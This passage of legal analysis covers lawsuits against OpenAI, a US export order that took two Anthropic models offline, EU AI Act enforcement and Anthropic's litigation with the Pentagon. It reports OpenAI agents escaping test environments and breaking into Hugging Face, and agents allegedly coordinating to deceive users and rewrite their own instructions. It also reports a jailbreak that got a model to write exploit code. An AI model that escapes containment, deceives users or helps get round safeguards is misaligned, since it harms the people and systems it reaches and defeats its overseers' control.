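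Uthmeier can't simply treat the pause as an admission of fault, because Florida's rules of evidence generally bar a plaintiff from using safety measures that a defendant took after an accident to prove negligence or a defective product. The rule is meant to keep companies from being afraid to make improvements. If OpenAI claimed that it couldn't stop training, he could probably use the pause to show that it can.

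### Can a Florida judge stop training in another state?

A court with power over a company can generally order it to do something, or to stop, in another state, because an injunction binds a person or company wherever they are. Tom's Hardware doubted that the order Uthmeier wants would have any force beyond Florida. The consumer act makes an injunction "effective throughout the state", but that phrase probably does not settle whether the order could apply elsewhere. Florida divides its trial courts into circuits, and the phrase ensures that an order from Highlands County also applies in Miami. If OpenAI disobeyed, the judge could fine it for contempt, and the state could try to seize OpenAI's revenue from Florida users.

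The Constitution is a more serious obstacle. Because OpenAI is a Delaware company with its headquarters in San Francisco, a Florida court has power over it only in disputes connected with its business in Florida. A Florida teenager's conversations with ChatGPT are clearly connected, but a training run for a model that no Floridian has used may not be. Altman lives in California and has reserved the right to argue that Florida's courts have no power over him at all. Uthmeier responds that Altman personally chose the features and safety policies of a product with millions of users in the state.

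A state also may not use its law to control lawful conduct elsewhere. In *BMW of North America, Inc. v. Gore* (1996), an Alabama jury had awarded heavy punitive damages because BMW sold repainted cars as new across the country. The Supreme Court held that Alabama could not punish the company to change its conduct in states that allowed the practice. California does not require developers to get outside approval before training a model, so OpenAI could make the same objection to the order Uthmeier seeks.

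The judge could instead forbid OpenAI to offer any new model in Florida until an independent evaluator has approved it. The Supreme Court has allowed states to set conditions on what companies sell within their borders, even when the conditions affect production elsewhere. In 2023 it upheld a California law against selling pork from pigs confined in small pens, although nearly all the pigs lived in other states. California's voters had passed that law, however, and a judge who created a similar condition under a general consumer statute would have a weaker legal basis. Florida has more than 20 million people, so OpenAI might seek approval for every model it planned to release.

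But that order would not cover models that OpenAI uses only internally, like the one behind the Hugging Face break-in, even though Uthmeier's evidence shows that work on such models is the most dangerous.

An order requiring third-party approval would also have to name the third party, or explain how to choose one, and state what that party must check. An evaluator such as METR could test a model, but no Florida law gives it a standard for approving one. The other requests would be easier for the judge to grant. He could order OpenAI to keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT, add warnings, change its advertisements and stop collecting young children's data without parental consent. OpenAI might object to the ban on minors on free-speech grounds, but it could carry out all of these orders without changing a training run.

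California courts have jurisdiction over OpenAI for its conduct anywhere because California is the company's home state, so the state avoids the jurisdictional problem Florida faces. On November 16, 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court under the Unfair Competition Law (UCL) and public nuisance law. He alleged that the attack on Hugging Face was "entirely foreseeable" because the company had knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

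IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI had told Bonta's office it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta wants injunctions, the profits from the alleged misconduct and $2,500 for each violation. He argues that the danger outweighs the social value of unsafe testing, which is much easier to prove than a claim that it outweighs the value of AI. He can also use the presumption in *IT Corp.* that favors governments, and he does not have to post an undertaking.

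Pusateri replied that the suit seemed to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major lab has found, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If Bonta wins, a judge could regulate how OpenAI trains and tests its models without broadening another state's law.

### The eight suits of October 14

A month before California sued, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia announced lawsuits against OpenAI. Each sued in their own state's courts, as Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026) noted in Law360. They allege that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia and coached people to kill themselves or others, according to the Associated Press' *States Sue OpenAI, Saying its Popular Chatbot is Hurting Children* (2026). Like Uthmeier, they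 rely on consumer-protection law and public nuisance. Iowa's petition repeats his claim that "mass shooters have been aided and abetted".

The states also want courts to bar OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure the models are aligned with human values, according to Report's *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026). Conversations with teenagers are weak evidence for such an order, but the attorneys general also cite the behavior of OpenAI's agents. Kansas Attorney General Kris Kobach accused the agents of "coordinating how to lie to and deceive their human users" and of writing themselves new instructions, according to RadarOnline's *OpenAI Hit With Lawsuit From 8 States* (2026).

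This request sounds narrower than Florida's because it applies only to self-improving models, but its scope depends on how "self-improving" is defined. A model that rewrites its own parameters clearly qualifies. If a model that writes some of the code used to train its successor also counts, the order could cover most new development. "Aligned with human values" is even harder to enforce, because people disagree about what those values are and nobody has a test that would *ensure* a model follows them. OpenAI could not prove that it had complied, so a judge who took the wording literally would be imposing a ban. Under Florida's request, a judge could at least check whether an outside evaluator had signed an approval.

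These cases were less than two months old in early December. Eight judges may reach different decisions, and OpenAI could face conflicting duties in different states.

OpenAI could also settle. In New Mexico's suit against Meta, a jury found 75,000 violations of consumer law, and at $5,000 each the penalty came to $375 million. The state then won an order worth $567 million to repair the public nuisance. At Florida's maximum of $10,000 per violation, the same number of violations would cost $750 million. Colorado, New Jersey and Kentucky also sued Meta, which led to a $16.7 billion settlement, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (2026). A company that settles can agree to conditions that a judge in one state might have no power to impose, such as outside testing of every model it develops anywhere. The states may therefore get more control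 over OpenAI's research by pressing it to settle than through an injunction.

### The executive order against state AI laws

The federal government has tried to discourage states from regulating AI. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order meant to replace state rules with a single national policy (ABC Color, *Jueza nombrada por Trump revisará demanda de Florida contra ChatGPT*, 2026). The order directed the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose AI laws the Commerce Department considered too burdensome.

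An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself. Only the Constitution, an act of Congress or a valid federal regulation can override, or "preempt", state law. The task force therefore needs a legal argument, not just Trump's disapproval, against each state law it challenges.

The lawsuits against OpenAI are also poor targets for Trump's order. The order concerns laws about AI, while the attorneys general are using laws on deception, dangerous products and nuisance that apply to every business. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group that supports Florida's suit, argues in *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* that companies that sell chatbots must follow the same statutes as everyone else. Trump's order also asked his advisers to draft a preemption law for Congress that leaves state child-safety laws alone. That exemption would help the states defend the parts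 of their suits that concern children.

The requests to control model development are more vulnerable. A judge who decides which models OpenAI may train is regulating AI, even if the statute he applies never mentions AI. The Justice Department could argue that one state should not make that decision for the country. Without a federal statute that governs model development, though, the department would have to rely mostly on constitutional limits on a state's reach, which OpenAI can already invoke.

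An act of Congress would be a greater threat to these suits, depending on how it treated laws that aren't specific to AI. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation with an exception for laws that treat AI like other technology, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Under a similar exception, Uthmeier could probably still sue over false advertising. OpenAI would argue that the exception doesn't allow a requirement to get approval before training a model, because that would treat AI differently from everything else the consumer act covers.

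## The US government order that took two Anthropic models offline in June 2026

In June 2026, the federal government took two AI models offline in a single evening without going to a judge, whereas the states suing OpenAI were still waiting for rulings late that year. On June 12, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license before any foreign national could use its newest models. Anthropic could not quickly tell which users were foreign nationals, so it shut out everyone, and most users did not regain access until July.

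### The shutdown and how it ended

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model, on June 9. Fable went to the general public with strong safeguards against its use for hacking. Mythos, which has fewer safeguards, went only to a small group of trusted organizations to use in defending computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon then found a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

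The two sides disagree about how serious the jailbreak was. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said it made a cyber weapon usable. He also said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that the company had refused, as the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) recounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. In *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published that evening, Anthropic wrote that the government had offered only verbal evidence, and that the technique essentially consisted of asking Fable to read some software and fix its flaws. It later reported that every model it tested, including the much weaker Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace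 Treaty* (2026). Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the jailbreak down, but as of late June the government had not publicly explained its concern.

The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, and Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that had been testing the models, was among those that lost access, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

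Over the next two weeks Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let approved organizations and their foreign employees use Mythos again, along with Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable worldwide the next day.

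Bove (2026) called the result "a fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. In his letter of June 30, Lutnick listed three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for releasing current and future models, and to report malicious activity. He reserved the right to bring the license requirement back if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed. He did not define a breach or promise the company notice, a hearing or an appeal.

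### How an "is informed" letter works

The Commerce Department controls exports of civilian goods, software and technology that could also have a military use. It does this under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, through the Export Administration Regulations. Usually it publishes rules that apply to every exporter, but it can also send a private letter telling one company that it now needs a license for certain transactions. These "is informed" letters take effect immediately. Commerce had used them to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

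Lutnick's letter to Anthropic required a license for any "export, re-export, or transfer (in-country)" of either model to any foreign person anywhere (quoted in News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). This included foreigners inside the United States because of the "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national on American soil as exporting it to that person's home country. Lawful permanent residents count as Americans for this purpose.

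Lutnick cited two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first is a regulation that lets Commerce require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military-intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia, or support their work. The second is a section of the 2018 act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Lutnick did not explain why either ground applied to Fable or Mythos.

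He did threaten criminal and civil penalties. Under the 2018 act, a person who willfully violates the controls faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. Commerce can also impose a civil penalty of $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and can take away a violator's right to export. Anthropic had hundreds of millions of users, so if each foreigner's use of Fable had counted as a separate violation, the company could hardly have kept the model running while it argued about the law.

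A private party trying to halt the same models would have needed a legal claim, proof of likely harm, a judge's agreement, and probably a bond. Lawyers at Chamberlain Hrdlicka thought even a temporary restraining order was slow compared with what Commerce had done.

Commerce did not order Anthropic to stop developing AI, and the company's American staff could keep working with both models and training new ones. But the order shut Anthropic's foreign employees out of Mythos until June 26 and out of Fable until June 30. Rozenshtein pointed out that those employees might include the researchers the company needed to fix the jailbreak.

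### The dispute over Commerce's authority

Three days after the order, before the letter became public, Rozenshtein wrote that the government's authority was "plausible". Export law covers intangible technology as well as goods, the deemed-export rule applies to foreigners in the United States, and Commerce can impose a license requirement by letter. He thought these rules fit a model's weights best. The weights are the billions of numbers that make up the model, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run a copy.

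But a customer who types a question into Fable never receives the weights, which stay on Anthropic's servers. A control on the weights alone would affect foreign employees but not ordinary users. To cut off users, the government needs to show either that the model's answers are controlled technology or that using the model is an export.

Rozenshtein thought the first argument had some force. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use another controlled item. That item could be software for cyberattacks, so an answer that helps someone write such software might qualify. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the *Harvard Law Review*'s blog, objects that Lutnick restricted the models themselves and never identified the items their answers would help to build. Most of what people ask Fable also has nothing to do with hacking, so a ban on all foreign use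 makes sense only if Anthropic's filters could not stop the dangerous answers, and the two sides disputed whether they could.

Commerce's past statements count against the second argument. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 it advised companies that letting a foreigner use software over the internet is not an export if the foreigner receives no technology or source code. Mayer Brown's lawyers noted that companies still rely on those opinions, which remain on the department's website. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to this kind of use. Its supporters evidently thought Commerce lacked the power to control it, though legislators sometimes pass a law only to remove doubt.

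The government's best reply may be to point to distillation, in which a developer asks a rival's model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has complained that Chinese laboratories do this to Claude. If foreigners can extract much of a model's ability by using it, then giving them access starts to look like transferring the technology. The *Harvard Law Review* essay responds by comparing models to ordinary software. A skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct a program's source code from its object code, the version that a computer runs, yet the regulations do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. The analogy is good but imperfect, since distillation may be much more practical than reconstructing a large program.

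Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former adviser at Commerce, went further and wrote that the letter was "so badly drafted it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all", as Gizmodo reported. On his reading, Anthropic could lawfully have left both models running, but it would have risked criminal penalties if that reading was wrong.

The order's worldwide scope is harder to defend. The military-intelligence regulation concerns a short list of countries, while Lutnick's order applied to all foreigners worldwide. Mayer Brown's lawyers accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce some reason to worry about foreign spies, but they knew of no precedent for a worldwide requirement on that ground. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* also called the breadth unprecedented. The article, written without seeing the letter, guessed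 incorrectly that Commerce was using its power over weapons of mass destruction, but its objection to the order's breadth applies equally to the ground Lutnick cited.

They also wondered why Commerce had singled out Anthropic. The company was already suing over the Defense Department's decision to blacklist it, and some people suspected that the export order was another punishment.

Four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick on June 18 whether other public models had the same abilities and whether Commerce had tested them by the same standard. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), also asked whether the department had consulted other agencies and notified the public before treating Anthropic's models as an emerging technology.

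Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export-control bureau, testified at a House hearing in July that no interagency review had taken place and that the law did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the State, Defense and Energy departments review export license applications but do not have to approve an "is informed" letter. Representative Pramila Jayapal asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. Kessler replied that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks.

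His answer about interagency review is reasonable for the military-intelligence regulation but less convincing for the other ground. The 2018 act lets Commerce impose an interim control by informing a company that it needs a license, but only on a technology that several agencies have first identified together, in a process that includes public comment. Unless an earlier review had identified models like Fable, Lutnick seems to have skipped a step that Congress required.

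### Why courts have little room to review the order

Even with good arguments like these, a company would struggle to win. People who challenge a federal agency normally sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a judge strike down a decision that is unlawful, poorly reasoned or unsupported by the evidence. Congress exempted export controls from nearly all of that act. The U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* section for export controls exempts them from the duty to invite public comment on new rules, the requirements for formal hearings, and the whole chapter on judicial review.

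The previous export statute had a similar exemption. A legal appendix to a National Academies report criticized it and argued that judges could review more of these decisions without endangering national security or the president's control of foreign policy, but Congress kept the exemption in the 2018 act.

A company can still claim that the agency acted *ultra vires*, meaning beyond its legal powers. The D.C. Circuit's decision in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. v. Raimondo* (2022) shows how hard it is to win on this claim. The Commerce Department had concluded that a Chinese company's spinning mill in Xinjiang used forced labor, and put the company on its Entity List, which names foreign firms that generally may not receive American exports. The company denied using forced labor and asked for a preliminary injunction. It pointed out that the part of the statute creating the list mentions threats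 such as weapons proliferation and terrorism, but not human rights.

Judge Gregory Katsas ruled against the company, calling its claim "a Hail Mary pass", a football term for a desperate long throw. To win, he wrote, a challenger must show that Congress barred review only by implication, that no other procedure for review exists, and that the agency plainly exceeded its powers and broke a "clear and mandatory" prohibition. An ordinary misreading of the statute is not enough. Nothing in the act clearly forbade Commerce to list a company for forced labor. Protecting human rights abroad is one of its stated purposes, and the act lets Commerce take any other action needed to carry it out, unless a law prohibits that action. Katsas added that judges owe the executive branch extra deference on foreign policy and national security.

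Less than two weeks earlier, the same court had rejected a claim by the shipping company FedEx. FedEx had objected to Commerce's position that a carrier can be liable for delivering a forbidden export even if it didn't know what was in the package. According to *Contrary to National Security*, an article on individualized export controls, FedEx might have done better under the ordinary standard of review.

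Anthropic's case would have been somewhat stronger than Esquel's. The 2018 act specifies which emerging technologies Commerce may control and how the government must identify them, and a judge might treat that as a specific command that Lutnick ignored. A challenge to the order's worldwide scope would be less promising, because the list of countries appears in a regulation, and Katsas doubted that an agency acts *ultra vires* when it merely breaks its own rules. Commerce could also rely on its power to take any other necessary action.

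Katsas also refused to examine the evidence against the mill, because that would restore the kind of review Congress had removed. Anthropic's main complaint was factual. It said the jailbreak was minor and weaker models could do the same things. A judge who followed *Esquel* would probably never have considered whether that was true.

Moloney (2025) wants to protect the Commerce Department's power to respond to new threats as judges reduce agencies' authority in general, but concedes that the department's listings often lack transparency and get little judicial review.

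Despite the exemption, a company could also bring constitutional claims, arguing that the government took away its business without due process or that a license requirement for software restricts speech. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein made the speech argument in the 1990s, when he sued over export rules that required a license to publish his encryption program. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit held that the rules violated the First Amendment. The court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules before the court could decide. Bernstein wanted to publish source code for other people to read. Access to Fable is harder to describe as speech by Anthropic, though Fable's users could argue that they have a right to receive information.

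### Legion LegalTech's suit

Anthropic negotiated over the export order rather than suing, and publicly thanked the administration for its "ongoing partnership". Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer in San Jose that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued the government in federal court in Washington on June 23, according to CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access*.

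Legion had built its product on Anthropic's models, and some of its developers, Canadians working in Canada, lost access on June 12. The company called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", because a software business that falls behind during a suspension may not catch up. It asked the court to set the order aside and said it would seek a preliminary injunction.

Legion had a much better claim to standing than people who fear what a future model might do, because it had already lost something specific, including what it described as a contractual right to use Fable, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). The government could have objected that Anthropic, not Commerce, chose to shut out Legion's American staff, but that would not have worked for the Canadian developers, whom the order itself covered. Money can often make up for lost business,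 but a plaintiff usually can't recover damages from the federal government for an unlawful order, and some judges therefore count such losses as irreparable.

Legion had a weaker case on the law than on injury. It argued that the order violated the Administrative Procedure Act, but Congress had exempted export controls from that act. It also relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a sanctions statute that gives the president no power to restrict "informational materials", which arguably include an AI model's answers. But Lutnick had not invoked that statute, so its limits may not have bound him. Legion's remaining claim, that Commerce had exceeded its authority under the 2018 act, had to meet the standard in *Esquel*.

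No judge ruled on any of this. *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, July 7, 2026) reported that Legion voluntarily dropped its claims within days of the order's withdrawal. Legion could have tried to continue the case under the doctrine of voluntary cessation, since Lutnick had reserved the right to reimpose the controls. But it had its access back, and continuing would have meant paying lawyers to challenge a withdrawn order. A plaintiff who drops a case at this stage can normally file it again.

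The controls lasted 18 days. A preliminary injunction can easily take longer to obtain, so Commerce could take another model offline and restore it before a judge decided whether the first order was legal. Developers also have to consider the threat of a new order. President Trump's June 2 executive order calls for a voluntary program in which companies show new models to the government up to 30 days before release, and it disclaims any licensing requirement. When a congressman asked what would make the next company cooperate, Kessler said companies now know Commerce has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". The administration reportedly finished the details of the program in August without publishing them. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the program voluntary "in name only".

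### The European Commission's powers over models

The European Union has a statute for situations like this one, the AI Act. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, has been able to enforce the act's rules for general-purpose models, those that can perform a wide range of tasks. Developers of the most capable models must also protect them from theft and tampering, report serious incidents, and assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as large-scale harm to public safety.

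The Commission can demand documents, and it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can then ask the developer to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious risk found in the evaluation, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model from the European market. The act calls these measures "requests", and these provisions carry no prison sentences, but a developer that ignores a request faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

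The act requires a "serious and substantiated concern" only for requests to reduce a risk. For a withdrawal, which is more drastic, the Commission has to find only that it is "necessary and appropriate". A court would probably interpret that phrase narrowly, because EU law requires every measure to be proportionate to its purpose.

A European Fable case would probably have moved more slowly than the US one, in which Anthropic had about 90 minutes and received no statement of reasons. The European Commission may begin with a structured dialogue, in which the developer can offer commitments that the Commission then makes legally binding. Before it restricts a model, the Commission must generally state its reasons and give the developer at least ten working days to respond, but in urgent cases it can act first and hear the developer afterward.

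The developer could also seek a fuller review by asking the EU's General Court in Luxembourg to annul the decision, which it would have a little over two months to do. It could argue that the Commission lacked the power, broke an essential procedural rule, misapplied the law or misused its authority. The judges can also examine the evidence, though on complicated technical questions they usually intervene only if the Commission made a manifest error. They can raise, lower or cancel a fine. The losing side can appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law.

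A lawsuit does not suspend the Commission's decision. The developer would have to ask the court's president for an interim order and show a plausible case, a risk of serious and irreparable harm, and a balance of interests in its favor. This test is much like the American one for a preliminary injunction. Lost revenue seldom qualifies as irreparable harm unless it threatens the company's survival. A large AI company with a good case might therefore still have to keep its model off the European market for a year or more while waiting for a ruling.

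As of early December 2026, the Commission had not publicly used these powers to restrict an Anthropic or OpenAI model. Euronews reported that by mid-October it had asked both companies how they test and contain their models, after each disclosed that its agents had escaped test environments and broken into other systems. On December 4, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

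The companies may argue that the Commission has no jurisdiction over those escapes. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI had not released the model behind the Hugging Face break-in. But the act also requires developers of the most capable models to reduce risks from "the development" of those models, as well as from their sale and use. The Commission could reconcile the two provisions by saying that a developer's duties begin once a model is on the market and then cover its further development. That reading would cover new versions of ChatGPT or Claude, but it would not clearly cover a separate model that a company keeps in its own laboratory. The Commission's power to withdraw a product would also be of little use against a model that nobody in Europe can buy.

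## AI companies that sue to undo government restrictions

An AI developer can also sue to undo a restriction that a government has imposed on it. Anthropic did this in March 2026, three months before the export-control directive, after the Defense Department declared it a "supply chain risk". The case is *Anthropic v. Department of War*, using the Trump administration's name for the department. The department wanted Anthropic to drop two safety limits and blacklisted the company when it refused. It was not trying to shut down a dangerous model, so the case shows how courts protect a developer from a penalty but does not test whether a government may halt an AI project for safety reasons.

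### The two limits on military use

The department had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 it awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. That fall it asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic thought Claude was not reliable enough to run autonomous weapons and might collect more information about Americans than its users intended, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

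On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without limits. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company.

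A supply chain risk designation lets the department exclude a supplier from sensitive systems without the hearing that a contractor normally gets before a ban. Congress created this power in 2011 because it feared that suppliers might slip malicious code into military systems. The department had never used it against an American company before March 3, when Hegseth designated Anthropic under the 2011 law, section 3252, and under section 4713, a 2018 law that applies across federal procurement.

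Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* (2026) explains that a challenge to a section 4713 designation goes directly to the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic therefore filed two cases on March 9. It challenged the section 4713 designation in that court and sued in San Francisco over Trump's ban, Hegseth's announcement and the section 3252 designation.

### Why Anthropic won in California

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California granted a preliminary injunction on March 26. She wrote in the *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling* that everyone agreed the department could stop using Claude and buy from another company. The dispute was about the other penalties, and she thought Anthropic would probably win on three grounds.

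The first was retaliation. The First Amendment forbids officials to punish someone for protected speech, and Anthropic had publicly criticized the department's demand. Hegseth attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his announcement, and the department complained in a memo of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government argued that it had acted because Anthropic refused the contract term. Lin replied that the limits had applied from the beginning without anyone calling the company a threat, and that the department could have just stopped using Claude if the contract were the problem.

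She also found that the government had probably violated due process, because it gave Anthropic no notice and no chance to respond. The government planned to keep using Claude for up to six months, so it could hardly claim that it had no time for a hearing.

Finally, Lin thought the designation violated the Administrative Procedure Act. Section 3252 concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and she read this as covering covert acts, not a supplier's open insistence on contract terms. Hegseth had not explained why milder measures would not work, and the wrong official had written the risk assessment. The day after the designation, the department's negotiator wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close".

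Anthropic easily showed irreparable harm, because three deals worth more than $180 million had collapsed and the company could not recover damages from the government. The balance of hardships also favored Anthropic, because the injunction did not require anyone to use Claude.

The government appealed the preliminary injunction to the Ninth Circuit in the spring. On August 27, Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims without a trial. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, but it still argued that it could not trust the company. Lin found that this distrust rested mainly on Anthropic's criticism. As of about mid-October, nothing further had happened in the California case since Lin made her injunction permanent, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026).

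Much of Lin's reasoning would not help a company fighting a genuine safety shutdown. Suppose officials warned the company, held a hearing, found its model dangerous and acted under a statute meant for such dangers. The company could still dispute the finding, but it could not complain about a lack of notice or a misused law. To claim retaliation, it would need evidence that officials were punishing it for something it had said.

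### Why Anthropic lost in Washington

The D.C. Circuit was less sympathetic. On April 8, it refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while it considered the case. The judges accepted that Anthropic would suffer some irreparable harm but described this as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. They weighed this against the danger of judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war.

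On September 25, the court upheld the designation 2 to 1. Judge Gregory Katsas, who had written the *Esquel* decision on export controls, wrote for the majority. Section 4713 covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it, and does not mention an adversary. Katsas held that manipulation does not require a bad motive, and that Anthropic had manipulated Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026).

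The two courts also described Anthropic's control over Claude differently. Lin found that the company could not technically enforce its limits on military use, because it cannot alter or shut off a model running on the department's systems. Katsas wrote that it could enforce them through training, before it delivers a model. He cited tasks that Claude had refused to do for government users. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic later resolved those problems.

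Katsas's reading could discourage safety work. Developers routinely train models to refuse dangerous requests, and under this decision the military can treat that training as a security risk if it interferes with something the military wants to do. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had been worried about sabotage by foreign adversaries, not about an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Seventeen former national security officials later wrote that no company could keep a promise to develop AI safely if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked could get it designated a supply chain risk, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

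The majority interpreted the same events differently from Lin and rejected the retaliation claim. Katsas wrote that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and that the department had kept giving it work and acted only after the company refused the contract term (quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026)). The timing cannot show whether the department was responding to the refusal or to the company's criticism, because Amodei's final refusal was also a public criticism. The size of the penalty was better evidence for Lin's view, since a dispute over weapons does not explain why the National Endowment for the Arts should stop using Claude. But Katsas was reviewing only Anthropic's exclusion from the department's own supply chain, which a contract dispute explains much better.

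On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed panel rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. The section 4713 designation remains in force, so the department can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defense work despite Anthropic's victory in California.

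### xAI's suits against three states

Elon Musk's company xAI has challenged state laws that apply to many developers, so Anthropic's best arguments are of little use to it. A legislature does not have to give each company a hearing before it passes a general law, and a law that covers a whole industry is hard to describe as retaliation against one critic. xAI therefore has to challenge what the laws require.

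Lawsuits by AI companies against government restrictions have had mixed results. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. xAI sought a preliminary injunction, arguing that the law would give away trade secrets and force the company to speak against its will. A federal judge denied the request in March 2026 because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win on either argument.

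xAI sued to challenge a Colorado law meant to prevent AI from discriminating in decisions such as hiring and lending, and the Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. A federal court paused enforcement in April 2026, but the state had agreed to wait, so xAI did not have to prove that the law was unconstitutional.

xAI also challenged Minnesota's ban on "nudification" tools, which turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nude images. A federal appeals court paused the ban. A pause of this kind is temporary and does not settle whether the law is valid.

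None of these laws would stop a company from training a more capable model. Minnesota's comes closest to limiting development because it forbids a particular use of the technology instead of requiring disclosure or care, but a company could comply by blocking one kind of image.

### Computer code as speech

Lin protected Anthropic's public criticism of the department. She did not decide whether Claude is speech. A company ordered to stop developing a model would have to argue that the model is speech, which is a more ambitious claim. The company could invoke the First Amendment even if a nonprofit had asked for the order, because a judge's injunction is an act of government.

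An AI company would probably begin by citing *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), which concerned the publication of Snuffle, an encryption program Daniel Bernstein wrote as a graduate student at Berkeley. Judge Betty Fletcher of the Ninth Circuit reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. The government argued that code also makes a computer do something. Fletcher did not think this removed the code's First Amendment protection, but Judge Thomas Nelson dissented because he thought the program was mainly a tool for encrypting messages.

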